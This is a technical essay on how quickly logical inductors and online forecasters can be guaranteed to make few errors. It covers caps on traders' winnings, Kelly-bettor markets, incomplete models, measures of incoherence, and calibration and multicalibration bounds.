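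Suppose the block of 1,000 is true. The forecaster's squared-error penalty is 0.25 for each of the 1,111 sentences so far, or about 278 in total. A rival that always says 100% has no penalty for the last 1,000 sentences and at most 111 for the earlier ones. The forecaster's regret is therefore at least 166, or about 0.15 per sentence. Each block makes up about 90% of the sentences up to that point, so this happens again whenever a block is true. The forecaster's average regret keeps returning to 0.15 or more, although it never made a bad prediction. If each answer had arrived before the next prediction, the forecaster could have learned from the first sentence of the block and got the other 999 right.

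The forecaster scores badly here because 1,000 sentences that share one answer count as 1,000 results. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by evaluating forecasters only on sparse subsequences whose outcomes are independent. If we take one sentence from each block, the rival that always assigns 100% is wrong about half the time and averages a penalty of about 0.5, twice that of the forecaster that assigns 50%. With this method, their algorithm eventually approaches the best possible predictions, but they describe their bounds on how long this takes as very weak.

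Such evidence can accumulate slowly. Suppose that the answer to a prediction made on day n arrives on day 2ⁿ, and that we count a new prediction only after the answer to the last one has arrived. If we start on day 1, the first five predictions we count are those made on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The answer to the fifth arrives on day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. Until then, we have only four results for comparing all possible forecasters.

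Delay matters less when it grows slowly. Quanrud and Khashabi, in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, prove that for some standard algorithms the total regret grows at most like the square root of the total delay, so the average regret shrinks to zero if the delays have a fixed limit. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (Hsieh et al., 2020) extends a range of existing results to delays that may have no limit. But if the delay grows in proportion to the number of predictions, so does the square root of the total delay. Quanrud and Khashabi's bound then no longer shows that the average regret shrinks to zero, and the delays in logical induction can grow far faster than this.

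The theorems about a logical inductor's bias depend on feedback in a similar way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that on any infinite sequence of provable or refutable sentences selected by an efficient test, the average bias keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove that it converges to zero if a fast program can work out each answer before the inductor has to predict the next selected sentence. In the block example, a test that selects every sentence doesn't meet this condition, so the average bias may swing forever.

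### One prediction that matters

Someone deciding whether to open a bridge needs a good probability for one particular calculation, and a guarantee that a reasoner will do well on an infinite series of similar ones doesn't provide it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate goal is a good probability for a single sentence. They work with sequences because these let them relate the sentence to others. For instance, the claim that a program outputs 17 on input 32 belongs to the series "it outputs 17 on input n", "it outputs n on input 32", and many more. The inductor eventually does well on all of these series, so Garrabrant and colleagues expect its probability for the single claim to become reasonable too, hopefully before it has the resources to run the program.

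The claim's membership in many series gives some reason for confidence, but no guarantee. The claim is the 32nd sentence in one series and the 17th in another. Each theorem allows finitely many exceptions, and nobody knows whether these positions are among them. If all the relevant patterns take more than 32 days to learn, belonging to many series doesn't protect the claim at all.

The stakes make no difference either. If the inductor prices the claim at 99 cents and it is false, a trader who sold a million shares gains $990,000, but a finite gain doesn't count as exploitation. Giving the important prediction more weight in a test doesn't help. The bias theorems let a test give each prediction any weight from 0 to 1, as long as the total weight is infinite, so any single prediction's share of the total goes to zero in the limit. For example, if we give the bridge a weight of 1 and every other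 prediction a weight of one millionth, the bridge accounts for only about 0.1% of the total weight after a billion other predictions.

Having a date would not solve this problem. Suppose we knew that the average bias over 10,000 predictions was at most 0.01. The reasoner could still be certain of 100 false claims if it got all the others exactly right, and the bridge could be one of the 100. To rule this out, we would need a bound on the error of each prediction, or some reason to think the bridge isn't unusual.

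### Are limit theorems enough?

A defender of logical induction can reply that limit theorems are normal in this area. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who start with different probabilities but agree about which events have probability zero. If they see the same evidence, each should expect, with probability 1, that their predictions about the future will eventually become very close. The theorem doesn't give a date by which this will happen, but statisticians still regard it as an important result about learning.

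The defender can add that no reasoner could guarantee a single date by which it will have corrected every error. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until day one million, nobody can tell them apart before then. A trader can also have any number of hard facts written into it, so some trader will always be able to make money from the market. It may be enough that the market eventually stops losing to each trader, because a single efficient trader can look for incoherent prices among a growing set of sentences, test many statistical patterns and search for proofs, all at the same time.

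The most important part of the defence is that the criterion is meant to describe what good reasoning is, not how fast one can achieve it. The ban on Dutch books has the same limitation, since a person can obey the laws of probability and still start with such foolish opinions that she makes bad predictions for a billion days. Nobody takes this to show that the laws are wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose their definitions to make the theory clear rather than the algorithm efficient. It makes sense to find out whether a computable method can have these properties at all before asking how quickly.

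This is a good answer to the complaint that the paper should have given one date for all sentences, because the argument about f shows that no program could calculate such a date for any logical inductor. It is less convincing as a reason not to want any finite-time guarantee, since Bayesian reasoners have one. If a reasoner starts by giving the true hypothesis a probability of 1/1,000, then the probability it gives to any series of observations, however long, is at least 1/1,000 of the probability the true hypothesis gives. We can therefore calculate from the reasoner's starting opinions a limit on how much harm they can do. The criterion provides no such number. LIA does, because it gives each trader a definite weight, but many other logical inductors don't.

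People trust asymptotic results about running time largely because polynomial-time algorithms have usually turned out to be practical. Logical inductors have no such record, which weakens the comparison with the rest of computer science. There is also no computable bound on how long a theorem's price takes to get close to 1.

The criterion can't be used to judge a reasoner's beliefs on any particular day, which is a difficulty for the view that it describes good reasoning. Suppose we have a complete record of a reasoner's prices for a thousand days, with finitely many prices above zero each day. If we continued the record with LIA's prices, we would get a logical inductor. If we continued it by charging 50 cents for "1+1=2" forever, a simple trader would exploit the result. This is true whether the thousand days were excellent or absurd, so we can't learn from the record whether the reasoner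 meets the criterion, and we would learn nothing about the record from knowing that it does. The criterion therefore doesn't let us do what Good wanted, which was to call a set of beliefs unreasonable *now*, once someone has found a contradiction in it.

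## How many errors the algorithm can make, and at what cost

The logical induction criterion allows any prices over any finite period, but LIA's rule for setting prices limits how much money each trader can ever make. The market loses money on errors that a trader can exploit, so limiting the trader's winnings also limits those errors. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al.) doesn't state such limits, but combining the lemmas in its proof gives explicit numbers.

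### A cap on each trader's winnings

The proof that LIA meets the criterion compares the firm that combines all the efficient traders with trader k's copy that has a budget of b dollars. The firm's worth is at least 2^(−k−b) times the copy's worth, minus $2, but it always stays below $1. So in every plausible world,

copy's worth < 3 × 2^(k+b).

Suppose that trader k makes no bets before day k, when it joins the firm, and that it is never b dollars or more behind. Its copy with budget b then makes the same trades, so the cap applies to the trader itself. If the twentieth trader on the list meets these conditions with b = 2, it never gets more than 3 × 2²² = $12,582,912 ahead, however long LIA runs and whatever the deductive process publishes.

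A more careful count halves the figure, because the copies with budgets of $3, $4 and so on also make the same trades as the original, and together have the same weight in the firm as the $2 copy. The simpler formula is good enough for what follows.

### From winnings to errors

Suppose trader 20 follows a sequence of theorems, a new one each day. It buys a share whenever the price is 90 cents or less, unless it already holds two shares awaiting proof. Its strategy must be continuous, so its order shrinks gradually to zero between 90 and 95 cents, but this changes little. The trader never has more than $1.90 at risk, and each share bought at 90 cents or less earns at least 10 cents once the theorem is proved. Since the trader's winnings stay below $12,582,912, LIA can make fewer than 125,829,120 of these errors, plus any that occur while the trader already holds two unproven shares.

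The same reasoning limits statistical errors, but the trader needs a larger budget to withstand bad luck. Suppose LIA keeps pricing a certain kind of sentence at 80 cents although only half of these sentences are true. A trader who sells one share of each gains 80 cents when the sentence is false and loses 20 cents when it is true, for an average gain of 30 cents. At that rate, the same cap allows about 42 million errors. But if the first ten sentences are all true, the trader loses $2 and its $2 copy stops trading. Copies with larger budgets keep trading, but each extra dollar of budget doubles the cap.

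There is also a limit on how often the price of a single sentence A can swing between 40 and 60 cents. The trader that the convergence proof uses for these swings is worth at least 0.10S − 0.45 dollars after selling S shares, so a $1 budget is enough. If it is trader 20, its worth stays below 3 × 2²¹ = $6,291,456, so S stays below about 63 million. The price of A can therefore rise from 40 cents or less to 60 cents or more at most about 63 million times after day 20.

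In general, if the two prices are p − ε and p + ε, each full swing earns the trader at least ε dollars, and the number of swings is less than

(3 × 2^(k+1) + 1) / ε.

A trader earns less from narrower swings, so LIA can make more of them. With the same k, it can make at most about 1.3 billion swings between 49.5 and 50.5 cents.

This trader profits by selling its shares at a higher price, so it doesn't matter whether anyone ever proves or refutes A. The limit therefore holds even for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

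### What the cap leaves out

None of these limits restricts when the errors happen. The price of A could stay at 40 cents for a billion days, rise to 60 cents, and stay there for a trillion more. Someone who has counted ten swings knows that at most 63 million can follow, but can't tell whether there will be an eleventh. So the limit is consistent with the result that no program can calculate when a theorem's price gets close to $1.

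The cap also doesn't cover errors made while earlier bets are waiting for proofs. If the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 10ⁿ and trader 20 buys shares on days 20 and 21, it can't bet again until day 10²⁰, so it makes no money from any theorem that LIA misprices in between.

To hold 100 shares at once, the trader would need a budget of nearly $100, which would make its cap about 2⁹⁸ times as large. It does better to keep a $1 budget and buy a hundredth of a share each time. Each error then earns it a tenth of a cent, so the cap of $6,291,456 allows about 6.3 billion errors, as long as no more than 100 are waiting for a proof at once. But if the number of unsettled errors keeps growing, no fixed order size is small enough. The trader has to keep reducing its orders, and its total profit from infinitely many errors may then be finite.

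### Where a trader stands on the list

The cap doubles with each place on the list, so the order of the list matters a great deal. LIA's proof works for any order, and one natural choice is to list shorter programs first. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text), so a typical one would come somewhere around place 2¹⁰⁰, and its cap would have more than 10²⁹ digits. It would join the firm only on about day 2¹⁰⁰, and until then LIA could make any number of errors that this trader would have exploited.

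Much of this comes from the weights 2^(−k), which shrink faster than the proof requires. The proof works with any positive weights that a program can calculate and that add up to at most 1, such as 1/(k(k + 1)). Trader 20 then has a weight of 1/420 instead of 1/1,048,576. With a $2 budget, its cap falls from $12,582,912 to 3 × 420 × 4 = $5,040, which allows 50,400 errors of 10 cents each.

One could also give each program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), with programs written in a code that keeps the total weight at 1 or less. The cap for a 100-bit program with a $2 budget would then be about 10³¹ dollars. A long program would still have a higher cap than a short one, which seems reasonable because a reasoner should need more evidence to learn a more complicated pattern. But the firm would still have to take on traders gradually, because running every program of up to 100 bits on day 100 would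 mean running about 10³⁰ programs that day.

### Traders who reinvest

The traders described so far bet the same amount however rich they are. A trader that reinvests its winnings reaches the cap much sooner, which puts a much lower limit on how many errors the algorithm can make.

Suppose a trader starts with $1, and let w be that dollar plus its profits from settled bets. When a theorem costs 90 cents or less, it buys w/2 shares, then waits for the proof before betting again. It pays at most 0.45w and gets back 0.50w, so w grows by at least 5% each time. Even with the gradual cut-off between 90 and 95 cents, it never risks as much as half of w, and a $1 budget is enough. After N such errors, w is at least 1.05^N, so

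1.05^N < 1 + 3 × 2^(k+1).

For k = 20, this allows at most 320 errors. The table compares this trader with one that buys a single share at a time. Both have a $1 budget and only one bet open at once.

| Place on the list (k) | Most errors if it buys one share each time | Most errors if it reinvests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61,440 | 178 |
| 20 | 63 million | 320 |
| 40 | 7 × 10¹³ | 604 |
| 100 | 8 × 10³¹ | 1,457 |

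Each further place on the list now adds only about 14 errors. If the firm weighted programs by their length, the last row would apply to a 100-bit program. The reinvesting trader's program differs from the other one, so it would have its own place on the list, but a few places make little difference here. The table still doesn't count errors made while a bet is waiting for its proof.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves a more general result for a market in which every trader reinvests. Garrabrant and colleagues cite this market as similar to their own. A Kelly bettor chooses the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. If she thinks an event has probability p and the market price is m, she bets a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on the event when p is above m, and makes the corresponding bet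 against it when p is below m. Her wealth is then multiplied by p/m if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

Suppose two traders have 50 cents each, and one gives every event a probability of 80% while the other gives it 20%. Their bets balance at a price equal to the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. That price is 50 cents. If the first event happens, the first trader then has 80 cents and the second has 20, so the next price is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 cents. Someone who started out thinking that the two traders were equally likely to be right would get the same answer from Bayes' theorem.

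Beygelzimer and colleagues measure errors by log loss, which is −ln of the probability given to whatever actually happened. Let L be the market's total log loss and Lᵢ that of trader i, who starts with a fraction wᵢ of all the money. Each round multiplies the trader's wealth by her probability for the outcome divided by the market's, so she ends up with a fraction

wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ)

of the money. No one can own more than all of it, so this is at most 1, and

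L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

The market's regret against any trader is therefore at most ln(1/wᵢ), even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. For a trader who starts with 1% of the money (wᵢ = 0.01), the bound is about 4.6, however many rounds there are. If she assigns 99% probability to events that always happen, there can be at most 48 rounds in which the market assigns them 90% or less.

In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 Kelly bettors equal wealth and random beliefs, and had them bet on 150 tosses of a fair coin. The price stayed very close to the fraction of heads so far, even though no trader changed her beliefs. They also tried traders who bet only a fifth of the Kelly amount. Such a trader behaves like a full Kelly bettor who gives her own opinion a weight of one fifth and the market price four fifths. With these traders, the price kept fluctuating with recent results, because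 wealth moved more slowly to the traders who were right.

The theorem assumes that every trader learns the outcome of one bet before making the next. In logical induction, the answers may come much later, and money tied up in open bets can't be reinvested. LIA's cap still holds despite such delays, but the logarithmic limit then applies only to errors that a trader can bet on one at a time, with each bet settled before the next.

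The connection between a market maker's losses and regret doesn't depend on Kelly betting. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) shows that a large class of markets can serve as learning algorithms. In these markets, a cost function sets the prices and the market maker's loss has a fixed limit. The paper uses this limit to derive a bound on total regret that grows like the square root of the number of rounds, whereas the bound for Kelly bettors is constant.

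### Forecasting when no model is complete

Kelly bettors give a probability for every event they bet on. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts logical induction to traders who understand only part of what they observe. For example, in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, every second digit might repeat the one before it, while the other digits follow no pattern the forecaster could learn. A Bayesian forecaster needs a model of the whole sequence, and if none of its models is right, it isn't guaranteed to learn even the repetition.

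Kosoy therefore uses incomplete models, which are sets of probability distributions that contain every mixture of their members. The model "every second digit repeats the one before" includes all distributions under which that is certain, whatever probabilities they give the other digits. Another of her examples is a sensor that gives a random reading 30% of the time. If there are three possible readings, the model includes every distribution that gives each one a probability of at least 10%.

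She proves that for any list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts, with probability 1, get ever closer to satisfying any model on the list that is true. The proof gives each model traders that profit on average whenever the model is true and the forecast is far from satisfying it. To avoid running out of money, such a trader bets only when its earlier bets are nearly settled, that is, when the best and worst possible totals from those bets differ by at most 1.

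The theorem is asymptotic, but the construction uses definite weights. The trader numbered k, counting from zero, has weight 1/(k + 1)², and its copy with budget b has a further weight of 1/b³. All the weighted copies together can therefore lose at most π⁴/36, or about 2.7. The forecaster chooses its forecasts so that the combined trader never makes a profit. By the same reasoning as for LIA, the net profit of the twentieth trader with a budget of 2 can never exceed about 8,700.

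This does not yet bound the forecaster's errors, because the observations may be random, and a trader with a true model can then lose money for a while even if the forecasts are bad. Kosoy deals with this in her proof using the theory of fair and favourable games, but only in the limit. For sequences of 0s and 1s, she also expected a bound on the total distance between the forecasts and the range of probabilities that a true model allows. She expected this bound to resemble the usual regret bounds and to depend on the model's initial weight.

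The closest proved result seems to be a theorem by Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Their forecaster predicts one outcome at a time and has a finite set of incomplete models. They measure the distance between two distributions p and q by the squared Hellinger distance, which is

½ × Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²,

where the sum is over the possible outcomes. A forecast's error is its distance from the nearest distribution that the true model allows. If there are H models, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the total error is at most

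ln(2H/δ).

For 1,000 models and δ = 1%, this bound is about 12.2. If the true model gives a 1 a probability of at least 90% and the forecaster gives it 50%, the squared distance is at least about 0.106. With probability 99%, the forecaster therefore makes this mistake in at most 115 rounds. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, and doubling the number of models raises it by only six or seven. Each model's trader starts with about 1/(2H) of the money, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that share, as it does for Kelly bettors.

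The algorithm behind this bound is also a market. In the example, a 1 multiplies the wealth of the true model's trader by about 1.45, and a 0 multiplies it by about 0.55. The bet is fair at the forecaster's odds of 50%, where these multipliers average to 1, but if the model is right, they average at least 1.36. The forecaster sets the odds so that the traders' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If one trader's wealth kept growing at this rate, it would soon exceed that total, which is impossible, so the forecasts can't stay wrong for long.

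When there are infinitely many models, Appel and Kosoy replace them with a finite set that contains a close approximation to each one. If the models have finitely many adjustable parameters, the bound then grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. These results don't carry over directly to logical induction, because they apply to a forecaster that sees each outcome before making its next forecast, while a logical inductor may have to wait for proofs.

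A different definition of error can give a much weaker bound. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considers a learner that predicts a set of possible labels. A prediction is correct if it contains the label that appears and includes no label that the true hypothesis rules out. For any class of hypotheses, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds is either constant or grows as √N or N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

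The constant can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with answers 0 or 1, and one hypothesis for each question, which is that its answer is always 1 and the other answers may be anything. If the learner predicts "0 or 1" for the question whose answer is in fact always 1, that is a mistake, but it then sees a 1, which rules out no hypotheses. If it predicts "1" for another question and sees a 0, that is also a mistake, and it rules out only one hypothesis. The learner may have to make 999 mistakes, whereas ordinary online learning with 1,000 hypotheses never requires more than about 10.

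Appel and Kosoy's forecaster could avoid any penalty here by always predicting 1, which every hypothesis allows. Their measure doesn't penalise a forecast that rules out what then happens, as long as the true model allows the forecast. So a logarithmic bound may hold for one kind of error and fail for another, even with the same hypotheses.

### How incoherent are today's prices?

All these bounds apply to errors summed over time. One can judge a single day's prices by how much a bookmaker could be sure of winning from them. This amount depends on the size of the bets, so it has to be divided by some measure of their size.

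Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed measures of this kind in *Measures of Incoherence* (2003). The person who prices both "rain" and "no rain" at 60 cents is sure to lose 20 cents if she buys a ticket on each. One measure divides this sure loss by the most she could lose on each ticket taken separately, which is 60 cents per ticket or $1.20 in all, so her incoherence is 0.20/1.20, or 1/6. Another divides it by the most the bookmaker could lose on each ticket, which is 40 cents per ticket or 80 cents in all, and gives 1/4. If she instead prices each of three candidates at 40 cents, and exactly one of them will win, she is still sure to lose 20 cents by buying all three tickets. The first measure is still 1/6, but the bookmaker could now lose 60 cents on each ticket, so the second falls to 0.20/1.80, or 1/9. Whether these prices are less incoherent than the prices for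 rain therefore depends on the measure.

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue in *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018) that people who can't be fully coherent still benefit from getting closer. If a forecaster pays 60 cents for a $1 bet on rain and 60 cents for a $1 bet on no rain, she is sure to lose 20 cents. Lowering both prices to 55 cents cuts her loss to 10 cents and her squared-error penalty from 0.52 to 0.505, whether or not it rains. But not every move toward coherence lowers the penalty. If she priced rain at $1 and no rain at zero, she would be perfectly coherent, but her penalty would be 2 on a dry day.

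*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues (2024), applies the idea to AI systems that forecast events. It measures how much an arbitrageur could be sure of winning from the probabilities a system gives for logically related questions. Researchers can calculate this before the events happen. Systems with more consistent answers also tended to make more accurate forecasts. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a forecaster that gives 50% to every event and to its negation passes the check that the two probabilities add up to 100% without knowing anything about the events.

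For LIA, one can put a date on some kinds of coherence. Suppose trader k writes down a sentence Aₙ each day and compares its price with the price of "not not Aₙ". If the prices differ by d dollars, the trader buys 2ⁿ × d shares of the cheaper sentence and sells as many of the dearer one. It makes 2ⁿ × d² dollars in every plausible world, without risking anything or waiting for a proof. A $1 budget is therefore enough, and since its winnings stay below 3 × 2^(k+1),

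d < √(6 × 2^(k−n))

on every day from day k on. For trader 20, the two prices are within 8 cents of each other on day 30 and within a quarter of a cent on day 40.

This works because the trader can place orders of any size when it risks nothing. A trader that bets on an unproved theorem can't, because one large bet could use up its budget before the theorem is proved. The large orders make LIA's prices harder to compute, since the firm's order on day 40 can include a term 2⁴⁰ times as steep as an ordinary trader's.

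## Finite-time guarantees in online forecasting

The limits on LIA's errors don't come with a time by which they must hold, because a proof may arrive at any time. Online forecasting is a simpler problem. Each round, a forecaster gives the probability of one event, such as rain, and learns the outcome before the next round begins. Researchers have proved many finite-time guarantees for this problem, and most hold for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses to make the forecaster do as badly as possible.

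### Rain whenever the forecast is low

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a forecaster who follows the laws of probability expects to be calibrated in the long run. But Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no choice of starting probabilities guarantees long-run calibration for every sequence of outcomes.

*Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, describes a simple example of such a sequence, due to Dawid. It rains exactly when the forecaster gives a probability of rain below 50%, so it rains every day she says 30% and never when she says 60%. Her calibration error is the absolute difference between the expected and actual number of rainy days for each probability she uses, summed over those probabilities. Here every day adds at least a half, so after T days the error is at least T/2.

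This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because she initially assigned this sequence probability zero. If she follows a computable rule, anyone else can predict tomorrow's weather by running the same program. The self-referential sentences in earlier sections cause the same problem for a market.

A forecaster can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is to choose the forecast partly at random, so that the adversary has to fix the weather before seeing the forecast. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) showed that a forecaster can then be calibrated against any adversary, with an expected error of order T^(2/3) after T rounds.

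*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) summarises a later proof by Hart that shows where this figure comes from. Suppose the forecaster knew the chance of rain each day and rounded it to the nearest multiple of 1/m. Rounding adds at most 1/m to the error each day, or T/m over T days. Chance variation adds more error. If she uses m different forecasts equally often, she makes each one T/m times, and the number of rainy days on those occasions will typically differ from the expected number by about √(T/m). Over all m forecasts, this adds up to √(mT). The two totals are equal when m is T^(1/3), and each is then T^(2/3). For a million rounds, m is 100 and each total is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. The forecaster doesn't know the chance of rain, but the minimax theorem of game theory implies that some randomised strategy does as well without knowing it.

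The other solution is to judge the forecaster only by tests that vary continuously with the forecast. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces this idea to Levin and says that Kakade and Foster, and separately Takemura and colleagues, rediscovered it. Against Dawid's adversary, a forecaster who passes all such tests gives forecasts that get ever closer to 50%. It still rains exactly when they are below 50%, but nobody who reads the forecasts with finite precision can tell which side of 50% they are on. A critic with exact numbers could object that every forecast is on the wrong side. The forecaster can answer this objection by adding a little randomness, for instance by tossing a coin to turn 87.5% into 85% or 90% after the adversary has fixed the outcome.

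### Defeating a known gambler

Vovk and colleagues describe a test as a gambler who bets at the forecaster's odds and discredits her by getting rich. Before each forecast, the gambler announces how many tickets it will buy at every possible price p, as a continuous function S(p). A ticket pays $1 if the event happens, and a negative number means selling. The forecaster chooses a price at which S(p) is zero, if there is one. Otherwise, because S is continuous, the gambler must be buying at every price or selling at every price, and she forecasts 1 if it is buying and 0 if it is selling. The gambler then gains nothing, whether or not the event happens.

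MarketMaker does the same for LIA, though it has to set many prices at once and allows a small tolerance. A single yes-or-no event doesn't require Brouwer's theorem, because a continuous function that changes sign must pass through zero. *Predictions as statements and decisions* includes a version by Takemura for events with any finite number of outcomes.

Any continuous betting test can be turned into a forecasting method. Vovk and colleagues turned a calibration test into a forecasting program and ran it on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is a one after k ones in n bits. The program's forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose again when the ones began, though they stayed near 50% for a while on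 the way up.

The method's forecasts are only as good as the test they are designed to pass. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that if the test is whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain, the method predicts with complete certainty that today's weather will be the same as yesterday's. These forecasts pass almost perfectly, because their total bias never exceeds 1, but few people would want them. Useful forecasts require many tests at once.

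### A bound for many tests at once

Suppose there are N tests. Test i gives each round a weight fᵢ(p) between 0 and 1, which may depend on anything known before the outcome and must vary continuously with the forecast p. One test might give a weight of 1 to every winter day. Another might give a weight of 1 to a forecast of 30%, falling steadily to 0 at 25% and 35%. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The total bias on test i is

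Bᵢ = the sum of fᵢ(p) × (p − y) over all rounds so far,

which is positive if the forecasts have been too high. Perdomo and Recht keep all these totals small by controlling the sum of their squares. After a round with forecast p and outcome y, that sum becomes

ΣBᵢ² + 2(p − y)S(p) + (p − y)²Σfᵢ(p)²,

where S(p) = Σfᵢ(p)Bᵢ, using the totals from before the round. The last term is at most N, because p − y is between −1 and 1 and there are N weights of at most 1. The forecaster can keep the middle term from being positive as follows:

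- If S(0) is zero or more, forecast 0. Then p − y is 0 or −1.
- If S(1) is zero or less, forecast 1. Then p − y is 0 or 1.
- Otherwise S is negative at 0 and positive at 1, so forecast a p between them where S(p) is zero.

The sum of squares therefore grows by at most N per round. After T rounds it is at most NT, so no single total can be larger than √(NT). Dividing by T gives

average bias on every test ≤ √(N/T).

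For 100 tests and a million rounds, this is 0.01.

For example, suppose there are two tests, one with weight 1 on every round and one whose weight is the forecast itself. Their totals so far are −3 and 5, which means that low forecasts have been too low and high ones too high. Then S(p) = −3 + 5p, and the forecaster says 60%. If it rains, the totals become −3.4 and 4.76, and the sum of their squares goes from 34 to about 34.2. If it stays dry, they become −2.4 and 5.36, and the sum goes to about 34.5. In both cases the sum grows by less than 2.

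The bound holds with certainty for every sequence of outcomes, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Achieving it also takes little computation. The forecaster finds p by repeatedly halving an interval, so with 100 tests, 20 halvings take about 2,000 weight evaluations each round. Perdomo and Recht point out that a sufficiently accurate approximate zero gives a bound of the same order.

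However, the average is over all T rounds, so the bound can be weak for tests that rarely apply. With 100 tests and a million rounds, the total bias on each test is at most 10,000. A test that selects only 10,000 of these rounds could have the maximum bias of 1 on every one of them. If at most one test applies in any round, the sum of squares grows by at most 1 per round, and the total bias on each test is at most 1,000. The average bias on those 10,000 rounds is then at most 0.1.

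A different way of adding up the biases makes the number of tests matter much less. Choose a small positive number η and replace the sum of squares with

Σ(e^(ηBᵢ) + e^(−ηBᵢ)),

which grows very fast if any one total becomes large. The forecaster uses the same three rules, with e^(ηBᵢ) − e^(−ηBᵢ) in place of Bᵢ in S(p). The sum starts at 2N, and each round multiplies it by at most e^(η²/2). No single term can exceed the whole sum, so

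|Bᵢ| ≤ ln(2N)/η + ηT/2.

With N tests and T rounds, the best choice of η makes the average bias at most √(2 ln(2N)/T). For 100 tests and a million rounds, this bound is 0.0033. For a million tests and the same number of rounds, it is only 0.0054, whereas a bound of √(N/T) would be 1.

### How small can the calibration error be?

Ordinary calibration is more demanding than any finite list of continuous tests, because it puts different forecasts, even 70% and 70.1%, in separate groups. In 2004, Kakade and Foster proposed a less strict measure, often called smooth or weak calibration, which uses every test whose weight changes by no more than the forecast does. There are infinitely many such tests, but Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting keeps the total bias on each of them below √(2T) after T rounds, or about 1,400 after a million.

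For ordinary calibration, the best possible rate is still unknown. Fair coin tosses alone force an error of order √T. In 2021, Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528. The best upper bound was T^(2/3) for more than two decades, until Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues reduced the exponent by a small, unspecified amount in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024).

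To do better than T^(2/3), a forecaster must sometimes give a forecast slightly different from the probability she believes. Suppose she has said 70% on a hundred days and it rained on 75 of them, five too many. Tomorrow's chance of rain is 60%. If she says 70% anyway, the expected surplus falls by 0.1. Dagan and colleagues study this cancellation using a game on a row of cells, which stand for possible forecasts in increasing order. Each round, one player points to an empty cell, and the other writes a plus (a surplus of rain) or a minus (a shortfall) in it. The second player may also erase any plus to the right of the chosen cell and any minus to its left, just as a day with a 60% chance of rain lets the forecaster reduce a surplus at 70%. If the second player can always keep the number of remaining signs well below the number of cells, then some forecaster can do better than T^(2/3).

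Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, found a better strategy for this game and obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3. The table shows the value of each rate after a million rounds, ignoring constant factors.

| Rate | Kind of bound | Total error | Error per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(1/2), coin tosses | lower | 1,000 | 0.001 |
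| T^0.54389, Dagan and colleagues | lower | 1,800 | 0.0018 |
| T^0.662942288, Dai and Fishelson | upper | 9,500 | 0.0095 |
| T^(2/3), Foster and Vohra | upper | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The new upper bound is a theoretical advance but has little practical effect, because on the same assumption it would take about 10⁸¹ rounds to fall to half the old one. The proof also relies on the minimax theorem, so it shows that a forecaster exists without giving an efficient way to run it. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time forecaster whose error bound also improves on T^(2/3). Its running time is of order T^(7/2) log T. If the constant factor were 1, a million rounds would take more than 600,000 years on a machine doing a billion steps a second.

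The lower bound of T^0.54389 is more relevant to mathematics than Dawid's example, because its adversary chooses outcomes without using the forecasts. For any forecaster, there is a fixed sequence of outcomes on which the expected error is at least this large. Most mathematical facts don't depend on the forecasts either, so one can't dismiss the bound as applying only when outcomes react to them.

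### Calibration within groups

A forecaster who is biased in opposite directions in different groups can still be perfectly calibrated overall, because the biases can cancel, as in the earlier example of the sums and conjectures. Multicalibration requires her to be calibrated within every group on a given list, such as winter days, windy days or days when she gave a high forecast.

If there are only a few groups and they don't depend on her forecasts, she can run a separate calibrated forecaster for each combination of groups. Ten groups would need up to 1,024 forecasters. For longer lists, other methods achieve an error on every group of order T^(2/3) × √(log of the number of groups), up to further logarithmic factors in T.

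*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate when groups may depend on the forecasts, even if there are only three groups. In the proof, the forecaster knows the true chance of rain every day. When T is a million days, the chance cycles through about 100 values between 1/4 and 3/4. The three groups are the days on which she forecasts at least 0.01 too high, the days on which she forecasts at least 0.01 too low, and all the other days.

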